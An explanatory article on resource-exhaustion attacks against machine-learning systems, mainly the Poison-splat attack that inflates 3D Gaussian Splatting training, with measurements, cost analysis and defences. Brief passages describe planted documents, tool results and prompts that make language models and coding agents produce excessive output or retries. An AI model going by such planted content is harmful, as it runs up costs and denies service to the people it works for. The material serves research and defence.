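# Resource-exhaustion attacks on machine-learning training and inference

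## What resource-exhaustion attacks are and how their cost is measured

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a machine-learning system use far more computation, memory, energy or money than the job should need. The system may still produce the right answer, but the answer takes longer, other users of the same machines wait longer, or the bill is higher. One carefully worded question can make a chatbot write a reply many times the usual length. The Poison-splat attack alters photographs so that reconstructing a 3D scene from them can fill a computer's memory. "Sponge examples" are inputs that make a neural network use extra energy or time.

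These attacks can increase resource use during training, when software adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) to fit a collection of examples, or during inference, when the trained model processes new inputs.

### Two meanings of availability

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results are correct) and availability (the system responds when its users need it). For years, research on attacking machine learning focused on the first two. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the University of Cambridge's computer-security researchers, announced sponge examples as a first move against availability, after many attacks that made networks misread speed-limit signs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) gives the same history. The official US taxonomy from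 the standards institute NIST (2025) now lists "availability breakdown" alongside integrity violation and privacy compromise, and defines it as deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a system.

"Availability" has a second use in this field, where "availability poisoning" usually means ruining a model's accuracy. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) defines it as making small changes to training data to lower the model's overall test accuracy. NIST describes an early case in which attackers sent spam filled with words from legitimate mail. The spam filter learned from these messages and then flagged so much legitimate mail that nobody could rely on it, though such a filter runs as fast as before. Some data owners want this effect. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes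 "unlearnable examples" as a promising way for them to protect their data. These are images with changes too slight to notice, and a model trained on them performs close to random guessing.

Resource exhaustion is the other sense, and it calls for different monitoring. Poisoning that ruins accuracy usually shows up as a collapse in the standard scores, as NIST points out. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that a resource-exhaustion attack can leave every prediction unchanged, often by design. A team that monitors only accuracy would miss such an attack, so it also has to monitor time, memory, energy or spending.

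### What can run out

A machine-learning job uses different resources at each stage. Collecting data, storing it and converting it into the form the model needs takes disk space and processor time. Training then runs on GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. GPU memory and GPU-hours both limit training. A job that exceeds GPU memory normally crashes, while one that needs extra GPU-hours keeps running, which adds to the bill or delays other jobs.

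During serving, when the model answers requests, the scarce resource depends on where the model runs. A sensor has limited battery power, and a car has limited time, because detecting a pedestrian even a second late may leave too little time to brake. A commercial service has a limited pool of GPUs that many customers share, and those customers have budgets. An attack that runs up a victim's metered bill is called denial of wallet.

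Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, and most services bill by the token. The model writes one token at a time, and each step takes account of all the text so far. It stops when it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's length limit. Nobody knows the number of steps beforehand, and an attacker who can delay the end-of-sequence token makes the job longer.

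The serving software keeps intermediate results in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at every step. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds for each token. The cache grows with the text, and simultaneous requests share the space, so one very long reply leaves less room for the others.

### Fixed cost and cost that depends on content

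An ordinary image classifier that receives every picture at the same size performs essentially the same number of multiplications whether the picture shows a cat or a motorway. An attacker can't increase the computation per picture by choosing the picture cleverly, so about all they can do is send more pictures.

Other stages do depend on content. Gu and colleagues give a range of examples:

- An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. More proposed boxes mean more comparisons.
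- Some hardware skips the zero values inside a running network. An input that produces fewer zeros leaves less to skip.
- Some networks stop early on inputs that look easy. An input that keeps looking hard goes through every layer.
- A language model writes until it reaches its end-of-sequence token.

Training with 3D Gaussian Splatting also belongs in this group. The method reconstructs a scene from photographs as a large set of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and the number of blobs depends on what the photographs contain.

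In each case, the design uses fewer resources on easy inputs, which lowers average resource use but makes it harder to predict for any given input. An attacker can exploit the gap between the average and the worst case, and the sponge-example announcement in Light Blue Touchpaper warned engineers about chips whose optimisations widen it. The effect of an attack on skipped zeros depends on the victim's hardware. The attack achieves little on hardware that never skips them, and Gu and colleagues note that commodity GPU software generally does not skip arbitrary zeros.

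The stages also differ in how quickly their computation grows. Duplicate removal in a detector is roughly quadratic in the number of boxes in the worst case, so ten times the boxes can require a hundred times the comparisons. Text generation is closer to linear in the number of steps, and an attacker exploits it by adding a large number of steps.

### The older relatives of these attacks

A resource-exhaustion attack can do damage with one well-formed request of ordinary size, which passes both the request counter and the size check. In the more familiar flooding attack, thousands of machines send traffic until the network link or the server's connection table fills up, and operators respond by filtering traffic and limiting the rate of requests. *CloakFEM* (2026), a study of attacks on engineering-simulation software, makes the same distinction, attributing the amplification to the computation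 that a single accepted input triggers.

Ordinary software has long had this problem. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed it with hash tables, which many programs use to store and look up items. A hash table computes a number from each item and uses it to choose a bucket. Items normally spread across the buckets, so each insertion is quick. If an attacker picks items that all land in one bucket, the program has to scan everything already there before it adds the next item. Inserting $n$ items then takes about $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons instead of about $n$. For 100,000 items, that is about 5 billion instead of 100,000.

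Crosby and Wallach built about 100,000 such items, all short strings, for the programming language Perl. Loading them took almost two hours. As a control, they timed the same program on strings of the same length built to attack a different version of Perl, and those loaded in 2 seconds. Against the intrusion-detection system Bro, an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem had the server dropping up to 71% of its traffic after six minutes. The Squid web cache slowed much less, taking 14.57 minutes to process the hostile requests and 10.55 minutes to process random ones. Some programs were safe because they limited their input. The Apache web server, for example, accepted at most 100 header fields per request, so even a quadratic cost stayed small.

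Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, have a similar weakness. Many matchers try one way of fitting the text to the pattern, then back up and try another if it fails, so a string that almost fits can force them to make an enormous number of attempts. Attackers have exploited weaknesses of this kind in practice. *SlowFuzz* (2017) records that they used hash collisions against PHP, Python and Ruby applications in 2011.

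Gu and colleagues regard attacks on inference as the same thing moved inside a neural network, and the comparison seems right to me, at least for the mechanism.

A hash function has a published worst case, whereas researchers mostly find resource-intensive inputs to a neural network by search and can rarely prove that they have found the most resource-intensive one.

### The amplification factor

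The usual measure of such an attack is the amplification factor, the cost of the attacked job divided by the cost of a comparable honest job. Gu and colleagues put the median of several honest jobs in the denominator. In simple notation,

$$A = \frac{C(a)}{\operatorname{med}\{C(h_1), \dots, C(h_k)\}}$$

where $a$ is the attacker's input, $C$ is the cost in whatever unit one chooses to measure (tokens, seconds, joules) and $h_1, \dots, h_k$ are honest inputs. Those inputs have to match the attack in everything except the attack itself: the same model and settings, the same hardware, the same number of simultaneous requests, a similar task and a similar length. If the attacker started from a particular honest input and altered it, the unaltered original goes in the denominator.

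Most of the trouble comes from the denominator. Suppose that five matched honest requests to a chatbot produce replies of 150, 180, 220, 260 and 900 tokens, and that an attack produces 4,400. The result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the five matched requests | 220 | 20× |
| Mean of the five | 342 | 13× |
| Shortest of the five | 150 | 29× |
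| A greeting that gets a one-line reply | 11 | 400× |
| Honest requests selected for their long replies | 4,000 | 1.1× |

The attack is identical in every row. Using the greeting as the baseline inflates the factor because it is a different task. The last row hides the attack because its baseline was selected by the quantity that the attacker changed, which Gu and colleagues rule out. They also advise against using any ratio when the honest median is zero. In that case, the absolute increase is the accurate measure.

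An attack's reported size can depend heavily on the measure used. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that call outside tools in a loop and usually carry the results of earlier calls into the next one. It divided all the input tokens of a session by the input tokens of its first call, and found a maximum ratio of 14,293×. In a session of ten calls where each tool result adds 500 tokens to every later call, the results add 22,500 input tokens in total. The ratio is then 2,260× if the first call held 10 tokens, but about 21× if it held 2,000. A benign ten-call session that keeps its history would also have a ratio of at least 10×. The study reports dollars separately, which are easier to interpret. At list prices, the worst attack session cost $3.40 and the most expensive benign one $0.025, a ratio of about 136, though only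 nine benign sessions had a price.

A factor also means little unless the quantity is named. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on an object detector that increased the number of candidate boxes about 188-fold but the time per image 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. *OverServe* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in business software, reports increases in three quantities that do not belong on a single scale: an average of 10.3× in tool calls on five workplace benchmarks, up to 93.88× in requests to a simulated set of apps, and between 12× and 53× in elapsed time on command-line tasks.

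Measurements of an attack's effect also need to include failed attempts. *CARI* (2026) reports that successful attacks on coding agents increased mean token use 2,004-fold, from 6,000 to 12 million. The attacker demanded 100 retries, and a different number would have produced a different increase. If an agent refused nine attempts in ten, and each refusal used as many tokens as an ordinary run, the expected increase per attempt would be about 200-fold.

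### What the attacker pays

An amplification factor measures only the victim's side and leaves out the attacker's preparation. Crosby and Wallach spent about an hour of processor time preparing strings for two versions of Perl, and a victim then took almost two hours to load them. On first use, the victim therefore lost about twice as much time as the attacker spent, far less than the ratio of several thousand to one that the loading times suggest. But the attacker can reuse the strings, and over a hundred victims the preparation comes to less than a minute per attack.

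Gu and colleagues want evaluations to separate the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, including failed ones, and to count only the extra consumption as the victim's cost. For example, an attack might cost $500 to develop and $0.01 per request, succeed one time in five, and cause the victim $0.40 of extra expense each time it succeeds. Each success would cost the attacker $0.05 in requests, so the victim's losses would exceed the attacker's total spending after about 1,430 successes, or roughly 7,100 requests. If the service also bills the attacker for tokens, the victim's losses may never exceed the attacker's spending.

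Few studies publish such figures. Gu and colleagues cite DeepSloth, an attack on networks that can stop computing early, as an exception: it took about 2 milliseconds of the attacker's computation per input. A high cost may not deter every attacker, since someone who wants to delay one braking decision in one car may be willing to lose money on it.

### Ways in

An attacker can deliver a resource-exhaustion attack directly through an input, such as a prompt, an image, or a printed pattern in front of a camera. The attacker may instead poison the training data, plant a document or tool result that the system later retrieves, or alter the model's weights. Several of these methods can cause the same bottleneck. For example, a prompt, poisoned training data, or a few flipped bits in the stored weights can each delay the end-of-sequence token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*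 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks of all these kinds.

Who bears the cost of an attack, and for how long, depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who sends prompts pays for an account and uses up its allowance. A planted document takes effect during an honest user's request, so it uses up that user's allowance and money. Altered weights stay in place until somebody replaces them.

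Poisoned data can make training consume more resources, or it can leave training's resource use unchanged but produce a model that consumes more at inference. Nearly all the early work focused on inference: of the six training-stage attacks in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' table, only one was designed to lengthen training.

*FragToken* (2026) observes that attacks through prompts or hidden triggers raise the cost of the malicious requests only. Honest traffic dilutes this increase too. If 1% of requests cost 20 times the normal amount, the total bill rises by 19%. A poisoned training job has no honest traffic to dilute the added cost.

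### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's model and settings, and can calculate which small changes to an input increase resource use fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. Defenders can use white-box tests to estimate the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what a stranger can do to a commercial service.

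Most published energy-latency attacks rely on white-box access, although NIST describes such attacks as requiring only black-box access. Of the 19 inference-stage studies that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tabulate, 16 worked only in a white-box setting, but six of those produced inputs that also had some effect on models the attacker had not seen. An attacker can also use a closed service's response times and token counts to identify inputs that required more computation, then search for inputs that require even more.

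## Poisoned images that inflate 3D Gaussian Splatting training

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) introduced 3D Gaussian Splatting (3DGS), a method for showing a scene from angles nobody photographed. During training, the software adds blobs called Gaussians wherever the scene still differs from the photographs. Whoever supplies the photographs therefore influences how much memory and time training takes, which the Poison-splat attack exploits.

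### From photographs to Gaussians

Training starts with photographs of a static scene. A standard technique called structure-from-motion matches features across the photographs to work out where each camera was. It also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points, and 3DGS places one Gaussian at each point.

A Gaussian is a soft-edged ellipsoid, densest at its centre. It has 59 adjustable parameters: three for its position, three for its size along each axis, four for its rotation, one for its opacity and 48 for its colour. Colour takes 48 because it can change with the viewing angle, and 16 coefficients describe that change for each of red, green and blue.

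Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The software picks one photograph and projects the current Gaussians onto a picture taken from the same camera position. Each ellipsoid becomes a flat splat. The software divides the picture into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels and lists the splats that overlap each tile, so a splat that overlaps 30 tiles gets 30 entries. It then sorts all the entries by tile and depth.
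2. At each pixel, it blends the splats from front to back until the pixel is practically opaque.
3. It compares the picture with the photograph and computes the loss, a number that measures how much the two differ.
4. It computes a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of that parameter's effect on the loss. An optimiser called Adam uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

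The blended colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th splat from the front and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that the nearer splats let through. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{D-SSIM}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the average absolute difference between pixel values and the second term penalises differences in local structure. Kerbl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and ran 30,000 steps, which took about 42 minutes on average for one set of real scenes.

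### How the number of Gaussians grows

The initial points are too sparse to reproduce a detailed scene, so training includes densification, the step that adds Gaussians. *Counting Contributions, Not Views* (2026) summarises the standard schedule, in which densification begins after 500 steps, runs every 100 steps and ends halfway through training. Each time, the software measures the size of the loss gradient with respect to each Gaussian's position in the image, averaged over the views in which the Gaussian appeared. A Gaussian qualifies for densification if this average exceeds 0.0002.

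A small Gaussian that qualifies probably sits next to missing geometry, so the software clones it and moves the copy in the direction of the pull. A large one probably covers detail too fine for it, so the software splits it into two, each smaller by a factor of 1.6. Pruning deletes Gaussians whose opacity has fallen below 0.005, along with some that have grown too large. Every 3,000 steps, the software also sets all opacities close to zero. Useful Gaussians soon become opaque again, and pruning removes the others.

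A clone or a split adds one Gaussian, so each round of densification can at most double their number. There are about 145 rounds and the rule sets no upper limit on the total. Seven doublings would turn 100,000 Gaussians into 12.8 million. Real scenes grow far more slowly because most Gaussians stay below the threshold, and the scenes Kerbl and colleagues tested ended up with 1 to 5 million.

Developers knew of this weakness before anyone attacked it. *Revising Densification in Gaussian Splatting* (2024) points out that users cannot directly control the number of Gaussians and may run out of memory if that number grows abnormally. Even with unpoisoned photographs, the rule can waste resources by adding Gaussians to regions that need no more, according to *Unified Loss-Aware Density Control for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026).

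A few large, flat Gaussians reproduce a clean white wall well, and the gradients there soon become small. An attacker can exploit the rule by covering the wall with fine specks in the training images. The large Gaussians can't match the specks, so the error persists, the gradients stay above the threshold, and the software keeps splitting Gaussians.

### What a million Gaussians take up

A Gaussian's 59 parameters take 236 bytes when stored as 32-bit (4-byte) numbers. Training also needs a gradient for each parameter, which takes another 236 bytes, and Adam's two running averages per parameter take 472. The total is 944 bytes, so a million Gaussians need about 0.94 GB. Without the gradients, the total is 708 bytes, which matches the figure in *HiGS* (2026) for the parameters and Adam's averages.

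The finished scene needs only the parameters. Kerbl and colleagues' finished scenes averaged 734 MB on Mip-NeRF 360, a collection of nine real scenes. At 236 bytes per Gaussian, that is about 3.1 million Gaussians. Training that many would take about 2.9 GB for the parameters, gradients and averages, roughly a third of the 8.80 GiB average peak that *SprintGS* (2026) measured for the original software on the same collection. With gsplat, another implementation of the method, the average peak was 4.86 GiB, so much of the memory use depends on how the software is written.

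*Cross3DGS* (2026), which describes a different implementation, itemises its own memory for an outdoor scene called *bicycle*. With room for a million Gaussians, it allocates:

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Gaussians, including gradients, Adam's averages and working values | 1.18 GB |
| Photographs | 687 MB |
| Lists of splats per tile, for about 8.3 million entries | about 170 MB |
| Buffers for individual pixels | about 90 MB |

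An attacker who leaves the number and size of the photographs unchanged can't increase the memory used by the photographs or the pixel buffers, but the Gaussians and the tile lists can both grow. *BoundedGS* (2026) explains that the number of overlaps between Gaussians and tiles determines the size of the sorting buffers, so a scene with few Gaussians can still need large lists if many of them are wide.

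Training time also rises with the number of Gaussians, because the software has to project, sort and update more of them at every step. With the fast renderer in *HiGS*, updating them with standard Adam takes longer than rendering the image and computing the gradients combined.

### The service that trains on uploads

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this dependence into an attack in *Poison-splat*, an ICLR 2025 paper. The victim is a company that reconstructs scenes from photographs its users upload. The attacker may be a customer or someone who tampers with another person's photographs. The attacker changes only the images, and the company, unaware of the attack, processes them with its usual software and settings.

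In the white-box case, the attacker knows which version of 3DGS the company runs and how it is configured. In the black-box case, the attacker knows that the company uses some form of 3DGS but not which version. This black-box setting is still fairly favorable to the attacker, who doesn't have to discover the method by experiment.

The attacker wants the photographs that will make the victim's training most expensive. Training itself searches for the Gaussians that best fit those photographs, so one optimisation sits inside another:

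$$\max_{\mathcal{V}^p}\; \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{G}^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{G}} \mathcal{L}(\dot{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{V}^p)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^p$ is the set of poisoned photographs, $\dot{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of images the victim's software renders, $\mathcal{G}^*$ is the set of trained Gaussians, and $\mathcal{C}$ measures the computing resources they use. The inner line is ordinary 3DGS training, and the outer line is the attack.

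Solving this exactly is impractical because the attacker would have to train a complete scene to test each small change to the photographs. The attacker also cannot follow a gradient of the resource use, because the number of Gaussians rises in whole steps each time a Gaussian crosses the threshold.

### How Poison-splat makes its images

Lu and colleagues replaced the cost with something easier to compute. They found that memory and training time rise with the number of Gaussians, and that the number of Gaussians rises with the amount of fine variation in the pictures. They measured that variation with a standard quantity called total variation:

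$$S_{\text{TV}}(V) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{\left|V_{i+1,j}-V_{i,j}\right|^2 + \left|V_{i,j+1}-V_{i,j}\right|^2}$$

where $V_{i,j}$ is the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The formula compares each pixel with its neighbour below and its neighbour to the right, then adds up the differences. A row of four pixels that all have the value 100 contributes nothing. If the attacker changes them to 84, 116, 84 and 116, the three differences between neighbours add up to 96, though no pixel has moved by more than 16. Unlike the number of Gaussians, total variation has a gradient, so the attacker can compute how to change each pixel to raise it.

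Lu and colleagues' naive baseline raises the total variation of each photograph separately. It works less well because the specks in different photographs don't match. A point on a wall may have a dark speck in one photograph and a bright speck in the next. No single 3D scene can contain both, so training tends to average out the difference.

The solution is a proxy model, a 3DGS scene that the attacker trains on the clean photographs. The attacker renders a picture from one camera position, changes its pixels to raise the total variation, and trains the proxy to match the altered picture. After the attacker repeats this across many camera positions, the proxy contains the specks as if they were real objects. The attacker then renders the poisoned photographs from it. Because all the photographs show the same specks from different angles, the victim's software can reproduce the specks if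 it adds enough Gaussians.

The attack has an unconstrained version and a constrained one, which keeps each colour value within a fixed distance of the original. In the main experiments, this limit is 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After every change, the attacker resets any value beyond the limit to the nearest allowed value.

### What the poisoned runs cost

*Poison-splat* reports its largest memory increase for the unconstrained version of the attack. Lu and colleagues ran it on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, using a computer-generated model ship from the NeRF-Synthetic dataset. Peak memory rose from about 3.7 GB with clean images to almost 80 GB with poisoned ones, a more than 21-fold increase. The number of Gaussians rose from 0.27 million to about 4.3 million, and training took around five times as long.

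Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) independently measured the constrained version in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*. They ran the published attack code on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a professional graphics card, and averaged three runs for each result. They tested the eight NeRF-Synthetic objects, the nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes and 21 scenes from Tanks and Temples, another collection of real captures. Each cell below gives the clean value, the poisoned value and the amplification factor for that quantity.

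| Scene or collection | Gaussians (millions) | Peak GPU memory (MB) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF-Synthetic, average | 0.29 → 0.72 (2.5×) | 2,513 → 9,833 (3.9×) | 6.3 → 10.0 (1.6×) |
| Mip-NeRF 360, average | 3.19 → 7.05 (2.2×) | 12,510 → 24,445 (2.0×) | 24.7 → 40.6 (1.6×) |
| Tanks and Temples, average | 1.75 → 2.89 (1.7×) | 7,408 → 11,276 (1.5×) | 14.0 → 18.7 (1.3×) |
| *ship* | 0.27 → 1.06 (3.9×) | 2,892 → 15,589 (5.4×) | 6.7 → 12.6 (1.9×) |
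| *hotdog* | 0.18 → 1.13 (6.1×) | 2,318 → 28,124 (12.1×) | 6.5 → 13.5 (2.1×) |
| *room* | 1.54 → 7.27 (4.7×) | 11,502 → 45,749 (4.0×) | 20.4 → 48.0 (2.4×) |
| *Palace* | 0.70 → 0.72 (1.02×) | 7,154 → 7,410 (1.04×) | 11.4 → 11.9 (1.05×) |

The constrained attack typically makes training take 30 to 60% longer and use 1.5 to 4 times as much memory. The increases can be much larger on particular scenes, but the attack has almost no effect on *Palace*.

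In Mip-NeRF 360, poisoning multiplied the number of Gaussians by 3.7 to 4.8 in the four indoor scenes and by 1.4 to 2.3 in the five outdoor scenes. This fits the white-wall explanation. The smooth walls and tabletops in a room need few Gaussians until an attacker adds specks, while the leaves and grass in a garden need millions even without poisoning.

Lu and colleagues highlight runs that exceed 24 GB because a common high-end consumer card has that much memory, and a job that needs more would crash. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the clean run that used the most memory was *bicycle*, at about 17.5 GB. Five of the 38 poisoned scenes exceeded 24 GB: *hotdog*, *bicycle*, *counter*, *room* and *stump*, the last only just. The limited version of the attack can therefore crash training on a 24 GB card, but it wouldn't on most of the tested scenes.

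The attack also slows rendering after training, because every viewer of the scene has to render the additional Gaussians. Chen and colleagues measured 91 to 132 frames per second for three poisoned NeRF-Synthetic objects, while Kerbl and colleagues had reported 180 to 300 for clean ones on the same model of GPU. On Mip-NeRF 360, the poisoned *bicycle*, *garden* and *treehill* ran at 38, 48 and 58 frames per second, against Kerbl and colleagues' average of 134 across the collection. The comparison is rough because the two groups timed different software installations and these three scenes are among the more complex ones.

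### Where the additional memory goes

The additional Gaussians account for surprisingly little of the additional memory. At 944 bytes each, the 1.13 million Gaussians in the poisoned *hotdog* need about 1.1 GB of a 28 GB peak, and those in the unconstrained *ship* need about 4 GB of almost 80 GB. Gaussians take up a larger share of the peak in *bicycle*, where the poisoned run's 10.1 million need 9.5 GB of 25.9 GB.

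Other runs confirm that the number of Gaussians alone doesn't determine peak memory. The poisoned *chair*, *ship* and *hotdog* all have around a million Gaussians, and their photographs are the same size, but they peak at 7.4, 15.6 and 28.1 GB. In the *Train* scene from Tanks and Temples, the attack added only 19% more Gaussians, which take up about 0.2 GB, but memory rose from 5.7 to 15.8 GB.

The tile lists are a likely cause, since they can grow without any increase in the number of Gaussians. The published tables give only totals, but a rough calculation is possible for *hotdog*. Its photographs measure 800 × 800 pixels, or 2,500 tiles. About 25 GB is unexplained after subtracting the memory for the Gaussians and the roughly 2 GB that the clean run also needed for other purposes. The tile lists in *Cross3DGS* take around 20 bytes per entry, so 25 GB would hold about 1.2 billion entries.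 To fill that much memory, the average splat would have to cover more than 40% of the picture.

That seems unlikely for Gaussians that training has repeatedly split into smaller ones. The original software may use more bytes per entry, and a few camera positions with very large splats could account for part of the peak. Another possible cause is PyTorch, the framework the original software runs on. It keeps used blocks of memory for reuse, and lists whose length changes at every step could leave many blocks of the wrong size. Identifying the cause would require profiling a poisoned run.

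The uncertainty affects what a service should monitor. A company that monitors only the number of Gaussians would have noticed little wrong with the poisoned *Train* scene, even though its memory use almost tripled.

### Victims that run other versions of 3DGS

Poisoned photographs made with an ordinary 3DGS proxy also increase the resources needed to train other versions of 3DGS. Lu and colleagues tested them on Mip-Splatting, which reduces visual artefacts when the viewer zooms, and on Scaffold-GS, which stores a set of anchor points and generates Gaussians around them with small neural networks. Mip-Splatting is the easier target because it keeps the original densification module.

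Chen and colleagues repeated the Scaffold-GS test on Mip-NeRF 360 with the constrained attack. The average number of Gaussians nearly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.4 million, close to the increase for the original software, but training time rose by only 8 to 31%. The *room* scene had 3.7 times as many Gaussians, but its memory use rose by only 12%, to 14.6 GB. The original software needed 45.7 GB for the same scene.

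The attack therefore transfers well in the number of Gaussians it produces, but poorly in time and memory use. Time and memory matter more to the company, because a run that would have crashed a 24 GB card with the original software fits easily with Scaffold-GS.

### What the attacker spends

An attacker has to train a proxy before altering any photographs. If this takes as long as a reconstruction from clean images, which seems a reasonable guess, the attacker needs about 25 minutes of GPU time for an average Mip-NeRF 360 scene in Chen and colleagues' tests. The constrained attack adds about 16 minutes to the victim's training. For Tanks and Temples, the attacker would need 14 minutes to add fewer than 5. These figures exclude the time needed to optimise the specks.

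With a single upload, the attacker probably uses more GPU time than the victim loses. But the attacker does the work only once and can upload the same photographs repeatedly. After two or three uploads, the victim would have lost at least as much GPU time as the attacker used on the proxy. The unconstrained attack on *ship* reaches that point sooner, because it adds around 35 minutes to a job that normally takes about nine.

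The attacker gains more by exhausting memory. A run that exceeds the GPU's memory limit fails, and other jobs sharing the GPU may fail with it. But the crash also stops the run from wasting more resources. Densification stops halfway through training, so a crash caused by too many Gaussians would normally come in the first half, and the company would lose only the time up to that point. It would lose more if its software automatically restarted failed jobs.

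An attacker can also raise a company's costs more easily by uploading unaltered photographs of a complex scene. The clean *bicycle* scene takes 17.5 GB of memory and 34 minutes to train, and only nine of the 38 poisoned scenes used more memory. The amplification factors compare each poisoned scene with its own clean version, but a company that accepts uploads must already be able to handle the most demanding scenes from legitimate customers. For such a company, the constrained attack adds to the existing burden mainly in those nine scenes.

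The headline multiple also depends on the baseline. The clean *ship* scene used about 3.7 GB in Lu and colleagues' tests and 2.9 GB in Chen and colleagues' tests, which ran on a different GPU. Dividing the same 80 GB peak by the lower figure would give a 28-fold increase instead of 21-fold. The absolute peak is more useful for deciding which GPU to buy.

### What a person would notice

A limit of 16 out of 255 allows each colour value to change by about 6% of the full range. Image researchers often measure similarity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher means closer. If every value in a picture changed by the full 16, the PSNR would be

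$$20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{16}\right) \approx 24 \text{ dB}$$

and any smaller change gives a higher figure. Chen and colleagues call the changes subtle. Someone who zoomed in on a plain wall would probably still see grain, though they might blame a cheap camera.

The finished scene also looks worse, because the software reproduces the specks. Chen and colleagues compared views of scenes trained on poisoned photographs with clean photographs taken from positions that training hadn't used. The poisoned *bonsai* scored 27.1 dB, and 0.64 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. With their defence, which filters out Gaussians associated with very fine detail, the same poisoned photographs gave 29.1 dB and 0.84. If someone else had tampered with a customer's photographs, the customer might notice the poor result, but only after the company had paid for the training.

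The unconstrained version doesn't keep the photographs looking natural, so it depends on nobody looking at them, which may be a safe assumption for an automated service. An attacker who uploads photographs from their own account has no other user to deceive and can use this version unless the company screens uploads. The constrained version matters more to an attacker who tampers with somebody else's photographs or expects a check. The 21-fold increase in memory and the peak of almost 80 GB come from the unconstrained attack, not from changes too small to see.

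Even the constrained results assume that the attacker controls every photograph. If some photographs stay clean, they contradict the specks in the others, much as the mismatched specks contradicted each other in the naive baseline. Chen and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, also gave the victim the camera positions. A real service has to compute those positions first from the user's uploads.

### Whether neural radiance fields have the same weakness

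Before 3DGS, the leading approach to this problem was the neural radiance field (NeRF), which stores the scene in the weights of a neural network. To find the colour of a pixel, the software traces a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network for the colour and density at a series of points along the ray, and blends the results.

In the basic form of NeRF, the developer sets the network size, the number of rays per training step and the number of points per ray before training begins. Lu and colleagues note that such fixed settings determine the computing resources a NeRF needs, whereas the resources 3DGS needs depend on the scene. Speckled photographs would make the scene harder for a NeRF to learn, and the result might be blurry or noisy, but each step would involve the same computation as before. If the number of steps is also fixed, Poison-splat's method cannot increase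 the total computation.

This protection means slower training for honest users on every job. Kerbl and colleagues report that Mip-NeRF 360, the high-quality NeRF method that introduced the collection of the same name, takes 48 GPU-hours to train per scene, while their own method took about 42 minutes on that collection. Even the poisoned *room*, at 48 minutes, trained around 60 times faster than an honest run of Mip-NeRF 360, whose workload is fixed. Mip-NeRF 360 needs far less storage, though, with 8.6 MB of parameters against an average of 734 MB for Gaussian Splatting.

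In faster relatives of NeRF, the amount of computation can also depend on the scene. InstantNGP, for example, keeps a coarse map of empty regions so that it can skip them. An attacker might reduce how much it skips by making empty space look slightly foggy. This is an inference from the design, and the size of the effect would need to be measured. The maximum slowdown would probably be smaller than with densification, since the worst case is a scene with no empty space to skip, while 3DGS can keep adding Gaussians until training reaches the halfway point or memory runs out.

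*RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends against *Poison-splat* by purifying the photographs before training. A service can also cap the number of Gaussians. As of March 2026, *Poison-splat* was the only resource-exhaustion attack on 3DGS that Chen and colleagues cited. The evidence that photographs can increase the computing resources needed for reconstruction therefore rests largely on one attack method, though more than one group has measured its effect.

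## Protecting 3D reconstruction services from poisoned images

The obvious way to keep training from adding Gaussians indefinitely is to cap their number, so that densification stops once a scene reaches the limit. Lu and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack and found that it saves memory but can ruin the rendered images.

### What a limit does to the picture

They trained on poisoned photographs of *room*, a scene that needs about 1.5 million Gaussians when the photographs are clean.

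| Photographs and limit | Peak GPU memory (MB) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no limit | 12,316 | 29.21 |
| Poisoned, 2 million | 14,192 | 19.03 |
| Poisoned, 3 million | 16,472 | 22.27 |
| Poisoned, 4 million | 18,784 | 24.11 |
| Poisoned, 5 million | 23,642 | 24.49 |
| Poisoned, 6 million | 36,214 | 28.02 |
| Poisoned, no limit | 46,238 | 29.08 |

PSNR is logarithmic, so a 10 dB drop means the mean squared error between two images is ten times as large, and a 3 dB drop means it is about twice as large. With the 2-million limit, the typical error in a colour value is about 29 on a 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 9 for the clean run. Lu and colleagues call the result nearly unusable.

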